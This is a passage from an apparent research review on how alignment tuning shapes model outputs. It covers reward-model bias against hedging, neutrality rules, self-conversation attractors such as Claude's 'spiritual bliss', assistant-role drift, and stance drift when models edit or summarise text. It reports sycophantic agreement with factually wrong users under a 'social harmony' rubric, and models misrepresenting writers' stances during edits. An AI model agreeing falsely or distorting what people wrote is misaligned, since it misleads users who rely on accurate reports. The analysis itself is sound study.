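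A calculation by Krasitskii and colleagues that traces training updates back to parts of the objective doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how much of the total suppression of emotional words each part causes. Their table splits each part's influence into a positive and a negative share that add up to one. The negative share is about 82% for the KL penalty, 75% for another part of PPO and 58% for the reward. The paper misreads the first figure as the KL penalty's share of all negative influence on emotional words. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), by the same researchers, puts the penalty's share of the total at 62%. That paper also gives variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the same three PPO settings, while another of its tables lists PPO at 0.121.

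In another experiment, relaxing the penalty only for emotional words raised variance from 0.121 to 0.158, which does favor their account. But if emotional words lower the reward, relaxing the penalty should have led to fewer of them. Perhaps the coefficient worked differently in their code than in the formula, which would also explain the backward trend.

The comparison with the SFT model isolates the effect of reward training, and together with the human ratings it makes some flattening plausible. The size of the flattening is uncertain, and its cause is unknown. A general reward for positivity does not explain the result well, because it would not flatten happy summaries.

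### Raters and reward models mark down hedging

Reward models give lower scores to hedged answers, which suggests that general preference does not reward caution. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions about capital cities along with the beginnings of answers. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty scored −1.86.

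The human choices behind that reward model showed a milder form of the same bias. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Raters preferred plain statements, which readers take as confident anyway. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty.

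They then compared training stages. When asked to express how sure they were, the base and SFT versions of GPT-3 used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the version that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback used more expressions of certainty. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and models from 2023 or earlier, but it suggests that preference training made these models hedge less than their base versions.

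Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one from the 2024 study and the leader of a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

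Developers could remove much of this bias. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers, and subtracted it. The corrected models scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong and direct answers higher on questions they got right, with no loss of accuracy on a general test. Developers who used this correction would be training on a different signal from the one the 2024 study measured. However, Fein and colleagues tested only questions with a checkable answer and did not train a model on the corrected scores.

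Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove the penalty for expressing uncertainty. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. It favored GPT-4o's answers in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% when they included expressions of uncertainty.

For most ordinary questions, then, general preference probably isn't the source of a tuned model's hedging, which may instead come from example answers in SFT, safety tuning or the base model. A penalty on hedging could explain why the most cautious sweetener text in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains became more assertive, but not why the most assertive one became less so.

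### Balance on contested questions

On disputed topics, by contrast, raters in the PRISM preference dataset wanted a model to engage with the subject and cover it fairly. PRISM encouraged its annotators to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Movva and colleagues found that a neutral tone without partisan language raised an answer's win rate by 9 points, while asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 and declining to express any view lowered it by 14. On abortion, answers with substantive information gained 11 points over those without.

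In HH-RLHF, by contrast, uncertain or deflecting answers lost 14 points. A reward model trained on both datasets has to learn when to reward caution, but it may learn only an average of the two.

The preference for neutrality in PRISM is also in tension with the finding that raters favor agreement with contested moral claims. Both can be true if people want a fair overview when they ask about a topic and support when they have already taken a side. A text in a transmission chain has usually taken a side, so the preference for support may be more relevant. The PRISM pattern also does not hold for all preference data, since training on UltraFeedback moved one of Bhatia and colleagues' models away from neutral.

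Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions on a disputed question fairly and stay neutral on divisive moral issues. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which the assistant should plainly call wrong.

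Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording instead of loaded terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. They should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Both companies therefore limit neutrality to questions on which they think reasonable people disagree, and someone has to decide which questions those are.

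These rules can enter training at several points. OpenAI introduced the Model Spec partly as guidance for the people who rate answers. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write example answers and to rank alternatives, so the same text shapes both SFT and preference data. In 2025 Anthropic described using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as answering so that readers could not tell whether the model was conservative or liberal. Neither company has published a comparison with a model trained without its rules, so these accounts do not isolate the rules' effect.

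Developers' rules mostly apply to what a model says in its own voice and are less demanding when it rewrites someone else's text. Anthropic's even-handedness test measures whether a model helps equally well with matching requests from opposite political sides. It separately scores whether the answers mention opposing views. A model that writes equally good one-sided essays for both sides does well on the first measure, and in a transmission chain it could pass along a one-sided text without adding opposing views.

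A written value can also change when it is turned into a reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they also had a rubric that favored its opposite. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with reinforcement learning, with an AI judge scoring each copy by a single rubric.

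After 1,000 steps, the copies trained toward the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The overall gap was still growing, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and just under 3 at the end.

Each pair of copies differed only in the rubric, so the comparison isolates the effect of the written instructions. It does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked values likely to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. They did not test a rubric for balance. A judge told to reward balance might count the viewpoints in an answer or might reward vagueness, and the two would lead a rewriting chain to very different texts.

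### Rewards for typical text

A reward for typical text would be one simple reason why tuning makes answers less varied. Suppose that raters give an answer $y$ a small bonus for being what the reference model would most likely have written, so that the reward contains the term $\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. With no other reward, the formula for ideal training becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}$$

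Training on a preference for familiar text makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, training squares each probability and then rescales, as in the earlier example of narrowing. This preference could therefore make a chain more neutral even if no rater cared about neutrality.

The evidence for such a bonus is suggestive. Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue frequent words, though only in one-word answers. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's reward score and how typical the answer was of one language model's writing relative to that of others. For each reward model, the average strength of the correlation was around 0.1, with values of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some correlations were negative, so the reward models favor the styles of some language models and penalize those of others.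 If several developers use the same reward model, their assistants may come to write more alike, and a chain that passes through all of them would then behave more like a chain of one model.

Preference probably isn't the whole explanation, since Karouzos and colleagues traced most of the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 Think models to SFT. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a series of models through a controlled version of the whole process. It found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-word predictions and the variety of its finished answers. Researchers who measure only one of these could blame the wrong stage.

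The table shows which way each signal pushes. Almost all the evidence comes from models' answers to users. Of the experiments covered here, only those on summarization had models rework a text.

| Property | Training signal | Direction | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | Raters' choices, reward models | Toward positive for some raters and questions | Moderate; the effect reverses in some data |
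| Agreement with the user | Raters' choices | Slightly toward agreement, more so on contested moral claims | Good for the data; few tests of what models learn from it |
| Emotional range of summaries | PPO and DPO after SFT | Probably narrower | Isolates reward training, but the figures are inconsistent and the cause is unknown |
| Hedging on factual questions | Raters, reward models, AI judges | Against hedging | Strong for the signal; base and tuned comparisons are old |
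| Balance on contested topics | PRISM raters, developers' rules | Toward balance, against refusing to engage | Moderate for raters; the effect of the rules is unmeasured |
| Typical text | Reward models, SFT examples | Toward less variety | Good for the loss of variety, weak for typicality as its cause |

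## Models talking to copies of themselves at different stages of training

When two copies of a tuned model talk to each other, both have the same training and no one steers the conversation. Tendencies too faint to notice in a single answer can come to dominate it. Copies of Olmo have repeated the same two polite messages turn after turn, and copies of Claude Opus 4 have moved from greetings to discussing cosmic unity. How these conversations end also differs between training stages, so comparing them gives indirect evidence of what tuning does.

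### How self-conversation differs from a transmission chain

In a self-conversation, unlike in a transmission chain, both copies see the opening prompt $x$ and every message since, so each new message is a draw from

$$y_{t+1}\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

A conversation may therefore stay on its first subject only because the model can still read the opening, so the measure of attractor strength does not apply to conversations. The visible history also encourages loops, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input and a message that has already appeared twice is an easy one to repeat.

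The roles in these conversations are also unusual. Assistants learn from exchanges between a user and an assistant, but here each copy receives the other's messages as if a user had written them. Both copies offer help, although neither has a problem to solve.

Self-conversation also has no source text to preserve, so it can't show whether a model would soften somebody's angry comment. It resembles the "continue" task more than the "rephrase" task. But if conversations from two checkpoints with the same base model reliably end differently under the same prompts, the difference must come from the training between them.

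### Olmo after each training stage

In early 2026 a researcher ran this comparison on checkpoints of 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. Two copies of a checkpoint talked for 30 turns, starting from an instruction to be a helpful assistant and one of five opening prompts, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" The researcher left the Think models' reasoning out of the conversations.

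After SFT, the Instruct model produced little but empty assistant phrases. Within 2 to 11 turns, each conversation was alternating between two messages, in which the copies thanked each other for kind offers or explained that an AI has no personal desires. The Think model behaved similarly. After 1,000 steps of SFT, it repeated a list of ways it could help, followed by a growing series of postscripts. After 6,000 steps, its conversations covered some actual topics, but all five ended with the copies exchanging identical paragraphs.

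DPO made the conversations more varied. The Instruct model wrote programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward. Early in reinforcement learning, the Think model discussed physics, gene editing and the vampire squid. By step 2,300, however, four of its five conversations ended in calm affirmations like "I listen. I wait. I am."

That last change is the least certain. In another late version of the Think model, only two of the five conversations ended this way, and one was still about the Fermi paradox (why we see no sign of alien life). With only five conversations per checkpoint, the difference between two and four could be due to chance. The researcher concluded that the finished Olmo models had no single attractor, since they talked about many subjects and often got stuck in long goodbyes.

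A reader of the results added a rough check for repetition by compressing the transcript files. Compression programs store repeated passages only once, so a file that shrinks more contains more repetition. The table shows how many times smaller the files became.

| Training stage | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17 to 54 (median 30, 13 files) | 20.4 |
| DPO | 15.9 (one file) | 16.5 |
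| Reinforcement learning | 14.6 to 17.3 (four files) | 15.0 |

These ratios support the drop in repetition after SFT, and an older generation of Olmo shows the same order. They are only a rough guide, because four files labeled as the same step-1,000 checkpoint had ratios from 17 to 54. They also can't be used to check the calm affirmations, because the list has no file for step 2,300 and compression measures repetition regardless of tone.

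The effect of DPO does not necessarily contradict Karouzos and colleagues' finding that DPO made the Olmo 3 Instruct model's answers less varied. They compared separate answers to one prompt, while in a conversation, each message has to differ from the ones before it. A model could tell much the same fantasy story in every conversation and still advance the plot within each one.

The comparison separates the effects of the later training stages, but it does not include a base model. The earliest checkpoint had already gone through 1,000 steps of SFT, which was evidently enough to teach it an assistant's phrases. A base model might loop just as badly, or it might keep changing the subject, so we can't tell whether SFT caused the looping itself or only the offers of help that get repeated.

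### Claude's "spiritual bliss" and what replaced it

The best-known endpoint comes from conversations between two copies of Claude. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic's report of tests run on the model, describes 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The opening prompts were again very open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom."

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript. The copies then expressed profuse gratitude and moved on to spiritual or poetic language, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Many conversations ended in emoji, Sanskrit words or blank space. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training for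 it.

Such openings may invite this kind of talk. A request to test how language models reply to each other in a loop might produce a drier conversation. But the opening prompt can't be the whole cause, because Claude Opus 4 reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

The researcher who tested Olmo found something similar with GPT-5.2, whose copies tended to design procedures and frameworks. When told not to do this and to talk as a person would, the copies began by discussing why busy days can feel alike, but by turn 22 they were building a decision system for choosing a ten-minute task. When the researcher also asked them to talk about climbing, they stayed on the topic but sounded like engineers diagnosing a fault. A firm enough instruction can apparently change the copies' topic more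 easily than their tone.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic compared several generations of Claude, again using 200 conversations of 30 turns per model.

| Model | Most common subject | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Cosmic affirmations and celebratory emoji (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
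| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, often about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end the conversation (55%) |

Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Bliss endings disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, and was 37 for Mythos Preview.

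So the bliss state is not inevitable for every Claude model. A difference in tuning could explain the change, but Anthropic does not say what caused it, and the pretraining may also have changed between versions.

Models other than Claude also reach this state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message self-conversations with six models from six companies, including one Claude model, and found that several converged on spiritual bliss. Similar pretraining text or similar tuning could explain this, and newer models may also have learned the pattern from the many published discussions of Claude's transcripts.

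### Small tendencies that compound

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one possible mechanism for Claude's behavior, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone and the increases compound. If every message were 5% warmer than the one before, the tone would be 1.4 times as warm after 7 turns and 4.3 times as warm after 30.

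One of Anthropic's experiments fits this account. When the copies of Claude Opus 4 could end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but typically had not reached the spiritual stage.

Compounding requires an existing tendency, and alignment fine-tuning is an obvious possible source of one. It might, for example, give a model a rosy view of the world. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B an 18-item psychological questionnaire that measures whether a person sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. The Instruct model scored clearly lower than the base model on good, safe and alive, and about the same on enticing, so if tuning changed this model's outlook at all, it made the outlook bleaker.

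The base model's scores are hard to interpret, however. Each item is scored from 0 to 5, so a model that answered at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which may well fall within the normal human range. The base model's apparent optimism could partly come from answers that don't depend on the questions. A model can also describe the world negatively while being very warm to whoever is talking to it. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that tuning makes models generally optimistic, but it doesn't rule out that tuning makes them warmer toward a conversation partner.

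### Courtesy with no way to leave

Another explanation puts more weight on the set-up. An assistant has to answer every message, so neither copy can end the conversation. Once the copies run out of things to say, they keep exchanging pleasantries, because a polite reply to thanks or a goodbye is more thanks or another goodbye.

This explains the goodbye loops in Olmo and much of what happens with Claude Mythos Preview. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a copy promised to let the next symbol be the last word. The other copy thanked it and agreed, and the first then sent a picture of a turtle. When Claude Opus 4 could leave a conversation, it did so early, while the exchange was still coherent, which also fits this explanation.

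Giving one copy the role of a human user did not solve the problem. In the researcher's test with Claude Opus 4.5, the "user" said it was leaving, and the two copies then exchanged several rounds of goodbyes and heart emoji.

Courtesy explains the length of these endings better than their content. It doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4 filled the time with Sanskrit and GPT-5.2 with decision procedures. It also fits poorly with the 13% of safety tests in which Claude reached such an ending despite having a task to do. The two accounts complement each other, though, because courtesy keeps a conversation going after its subject has run out, which gives a model's other habits time to compound.

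If this is right, self-conversation exaggerates what would happen in a transmission chain. A model that rewrites a news article has no conversation partner to thank, and the article gives it something to write about at every step.

### Sliding out of the assistant role

The researcher who tested Olmo suspected a different cause. Long self-conversations are unlike anything in an assistant's training, so the model may stop acting as an assistant and fall back on what it learned in pretraining. If so, tuning would matter mainly because its influence fades.

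In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide a way to measure such a slide. They had three tuned models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers for each word. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activity when answering as itself minus its average activity when fully playing a role.

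Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference pushes a model toward or away from the assistant role. A small push away made the models more likely to adopt other identities. A large push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, much like Claude's late messages. Qwen was more likely to invent a human life for itself, with a birthplace and years of experience.

Lu and colleagues then applied the axis from the tuned models to two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing the models toward the assistant end made them mention helpful professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and spiritual or religious purposes far less often. The contrast between a helpful professional and a spiritual figure therefore exists before tuning. Tuning places the model near the professional end, and a model that drifts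 away from that end may start using spiritual language.

Some subjects cause this drift. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the three models moved away from the assistant role when users shared emotional troubles or asked about the nature of AI, but stayed close to it when helping with code or writing. Copies of Claude Opus 4 usually chose to discuss the nature of AI.

However, a model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on earlier drift. That message predicted the model's position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its last reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Ordinary users could therefore bring a model back to the assistant role by asking for something practical. In a self-conversation, the "user" is a copy that may also have drifted, so the two could keep each other away from that role.

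The Olmo results fit this account less well. The SFT checkpoints got stuck on assistant phrases, so they seem to have stayed too strictly in the assistant role. The Think model looped after SFT but often became meditative late in reinforcement learning. If conversations reverted to what the base model had learned, checkpoints with the same base should behave similarly. Leaving the assistant role also isn't the same as becoming a base model again, since a base model has no default character.

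Lu and colleagues did not study self-conversations or Claude, so the resemblance to spiritual bliss remains suggestive. They did develop a tool that could test it. If $h$ is the model's internal activity at some point, $v$ is the axis (scaled to length 1) and $\tau$ is a chosen minimum, they replace $h$ with

$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

The product $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the model's position on the axis. If it is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds $3v$ to bring it back to 5. If it is above 5, nothing changes. This correction cut harmful answers to role-playing tricks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without reducing performance on standard tests. If it also prevented mystical endings in self-conversations, drift out of the assistant role would be part of the cause of those endings.

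### Debates between copies and between different models

Claude's talk of cosmic unity is weak evidence about what happens to opinions. Ko and Geiping ran a more relevant experiment, in which models debated copies of themselves on 20 topics, such as the death penalty, animal testing and school uniforms, for 20 turns. In one version, one copy had instructions and reasons to support the proposal, and the other had instructions and reasons to oppose it. In the other version, both copies were neutral discussants.

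Ko and Geiping converted each final message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. They report that each model's debates ended in a region of their own. Their main evidence is a separation score, which is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread $W_A$ of the model's own endpoints. All eight models scored above 1, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08.

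That threshold is too easy to pass. If the rival's endpoints have spread $W_B$ and the two groups have centers $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the score equals

$$\frac{W_A+W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

It can never fall below 1, and it would be 2 for two models whose endpoints had the same center and spread. A test on a two-dimensional map of the endpoints gives better support. Sorting the endpoints by model produced more distinct groups than nearly all of 1,000 random sortings did, although the groups were only weakly distinct, scoring 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Repeated runs of the same model also returned to similar regions, as did runs without assigned sides. The models' endpoints differ, but the regions are broad.

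The change in tone is consistent with both courtesy and compounding. Between the first and last few turns, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and the average positivity score from 0.16 to 0.48. Purely social content, such as thanks, rose from about 2% to 51% of GPT-4o mini's debating moves, but only from 3% to 11% of Grok 4.1's. Nvidia's Nemotron did not become more positive.

Hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10, so these conversations did not drift toward caution. This may be partly because messages of thanks contain few claims to hedge.

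After every turn, each model rated its agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. When the models had no assigned sides, their ratings settled at different levels. Grok 4.1 remained on the supportive side, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the neutral midpoint of 3. The ratings did not become steadily more extreme, which suggests that a slight leaning on an issue does not compound the way warmth can.

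These averages are weak evidence of moral views, though. They count support for the death penalty the same way as support for a four-day workweek, so a high average may only mean that a model tends to welcome proposals. Most of the topics are also policy questions rather than moral dilemmas like those other researchers have given to groups of models.

When different models debated each other, the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to move toward a neutral position, whichever side they argued. GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

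Some models also influenced their partners' style more than others. Ko and Geiping compared a model's final message to a different model with the two models' final messages when each talked to a copy of itself. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way from its own endpoint toward its partner's, the least of any model. Its partners began to comment on the conversation, as Claude Haiku does. In a debate about phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their agreement, and Gemini praised the insight and examined the discussion too. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 67%, but its only partner was the closely related GPT-4o mini.

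A text that passes through several companies' models may therefore not end up at the average of their separate endpoints, since some models concede more than others. How much of this difference comes from alignment fine-tuning is unknown, because Ko and Geiping tested no base models. Their set-up would suit a base model better than most because it presents the debate as an online forum discussion. A base model has been trained on many such discussions and could write the next post without assistant training.

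## What happens to a person's stance when AI writes, edits or summarizes it

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how AI affects a person's stance. In one, people who relied heavily on AI wrote more neutral essays. In the other, models turned mild opinions into strong ones and often failed to keep a neutral position neutral. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models to do and what they counted as neutral.

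### Essays about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it for less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to generate any of their essay with it, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. They then used GPT-4o to classify each essay's answer to the question as yes, no or neutral.

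The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people without AI. If the reported t-test compared neutral essays with all others, it would fit a rise from about 42% of essays to about 72%. The paper's introduction describes the result as a 70% change in stance "from for/against to neutral", which could be misread as 70% of essays becoming neutral.

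Participants were randomly assigned access to AI but chose how much to use it. Those without a firm view on money may have been the most willing to let the model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays did not convey their actual opinions, but the study did not measure those opinions, since the questionnaire before the task covered only AI and writing habits. Heavy users did say that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone.

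One participant's chat suggests how AI can make an essay more neutral. The participant asked GPT-4o-mini how money leads to happiness, which assumes that it does. The answer described the relationship as complex, listed seven benefits of money, and ended with the point that happiness levels off above a certain income. The participant, a light user, took the benefits and wrote an essay in favor. Pasting in the whole answer would have made the essay more neutral.

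### Edited drafts about self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues tested AI editing on 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their draft after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

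The students' revisions changed the meaning of their drafts slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in one direction. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found a similar uniformity in style when three models revised 300 personal stories. All three models shifted each of the 13 measured features in the same direction, for example by using fewer contractions and less first person.

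The car essays shifted in a shared direction, toward support for self-driving cars rather than neutrality, according to Abdulhai and colleagues' reading of the revisions. One student had given arguments on both sides before deciding in favor. GPT-5 mini's version kept the benefits and reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect. Another student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready", since the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence no longer made sense.

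Abdulhai and colleagues stress that even minimal edits changed the essays substantially. But for these edits they told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites large changes. When they asked only for grammar corrections, GPT-5 mini shifted the meaning by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for the "minimal" rewrite. The experts' feedback also interfered with the grammar test, because it covered content as well as language. On a second measure of meaning, adding the feedback to the grammar prompt raised GPT-5 mini's shift from 0.013 to 0.042. People who ask only for corrections, without attaching comments on their argument, probably face much less distortion than the headline finding suggests.

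The models' general revisions also raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed each by less than 5%. These increases are smaller than the rough doubling described in the paper's introduction. Part of the increase may come from measuring emotional words as a share of all words. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and words such as "the" and "this" by 25% to 50%. Removing words that carry no emotion raises both densities, even if the writer's attitude stays the same.

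A different measure shows almost no change in tone. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve argumentative texts, including three versions of the same students' car essays. With a tuned Llama model, average sentiment over all the texts went from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is consistent with Abdulhai and colleagues, because increases in positive and negative words can cancel out in a net score. Edits can evidently make an argument more forceful while barely changing its net sentiment. Persuasiveness ratings, given by language models, rose for nearly every model and dataset, and two human reviewers preferred the revised text 79% of the time.

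AI may shift verdicts as well as arguments. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers submitted to a major AI conference and compared a human review of each with one that a detector had classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews averaged 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the human reviews averaged 4.13. (The abstract reports a gap of a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3.) The reviewers who used AI may have been more lenient to begin with, so this small difference is weak evidence that AI changed their judgment.

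### Arguing from a label and reading the stance back

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stance stays the same when a model writes an argument for it and the same model then reads that argument. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who retrained partisan copies of Llama.) They used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model received a proposition and a stance and wrote an argument of at most 100 words without naming the stance. A second call to the same model, with no memory of the first, read the argument and chose one of the five stances. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on each proposition.

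The results for each proposition form a transition matrix, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the second call chooses stance $j$ when the first call argued from stance $i$. If a model preserved every stance, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Liu and colleagues averaged the diagonal entries over all stances and propositions to get a preservation rate. Random guessing would give a rate of 20%.

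None of the nine models exceeded 70% with the default prompts. But a model can fail this test by reading "agree" as "agree strongly", which is a much smaller error than reading it as "disagree". The table's third column therefore ignores strength and counts a stance as kept if it stays on the same side or neutral.

| Model | Exact stance kept | Side kept | Neutral kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 95% | 80% |
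| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 85% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 55% | 83% | 40% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 52% | 72% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 68% | 31% |

The more capable models mostly err on how strongly a position is held. GPT-5.4 kept the original side in 92% of cases, but it read 78% of "agree" arguments as strong agreement and 86% of "disagree" arguments as strong disagreement. Drift toward stronger positions was the most common error for seven of the nine models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma, the most common error was switching to the opposite side.

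Some of this exaggeration happens when the model reads an argument rather than when it writes one. Nine people labeled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". In 20 of them, GPT-5.4 had to disagree mildly. For each of these, the majority of readers recognized mild disagreement, but GPT-5.4 read all 20 as strong disagreement. If the same holds for other propositions, a model will exaggerate a person's stance when reporting it but may preserve its strength when rewriting the text.

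The reversals on this proposition, by contrast, happened when the model wrote the arguments. When GPT-5.4 had to agree mildly that AI should be abandoned, in all 20 arguments it opposed abandonment and called for careful regulation instead. When it had to agree strongly, it argued for abandonment as instructed. Mild agreement with an extreme proposal is hard to express, and the model seems to have replaced it with a moderate opinion about AI.

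Changes to the prompt helped little, except that asking GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, and also giving it more time to reason, raised the preservation rate from 59% to 78%. The extra reasoning mostly helped preserve mild stances, but it reduced the share of neutral stances preserved from 72% to 61%.

### Five passes in a row

Suppose the stance the second call reads becomes the starting stance for a new argument, and so on for five passes. If each pass is independent and every proposition has the average survival rate, the chance that a stance survives all five is the one-pass rate to the fifth power. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

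| Starting stance | Kept in one pass | Where the rest goes | Kept in all five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | 0.002 to "agree", 0.002 to the opposite side | 0.98 |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.777 to "agree strongly", 0.076 to the opposite side | below 0.001 |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.297 to one side or the other | 0.17 |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.863 to "disagree strongly", 0.001 to the opposite side | below 0.001 |
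| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | 0.008 to "disagree", 0.011 to the opposite side | 0.91 |

The figure of 0.17 for neutral is too low, because propositions differ in how well they preserve neutrality. Take two propositions, one that always keeps it and one that keeps it 40% of the time. Their average rate is 0.7, and $0.7^5$ is about 0.17. But after five passes, the first proposition is still certain to be neutral and the second has a 1% chance, so the true average is about 0.51. In general, if $q$ is the rate for a single proposition,

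$$\mathbb{E}[q^5]\ge(\mathbb{E}[q])^5,$$

with equality only when every proposition has the same rate.

How often GPT-5.4 keeps a neutral stance varies widely between propositions. Liu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.032 for neutral stances over 112 propositions, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.34. For 37.5% of the propositions, the model kept neutrality more than 95% of the time. These alone put the average survival rate after five passes at 0.29 or higher, since $0.375\times0.95^5=0.29$. A beta distribution, a common model for rates between 0 and 1, gives about 0.49 with the same average and spread. It also predicts that 39% of propositions have rates above 95%, close to the actual share. So about half of the neutral stances would probably survive five passes, rather than the one in six obtained by applying the average rate to every proposition. For strong agreement,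 the average survival rate after five passes must lie between 0.98 and 0.996.

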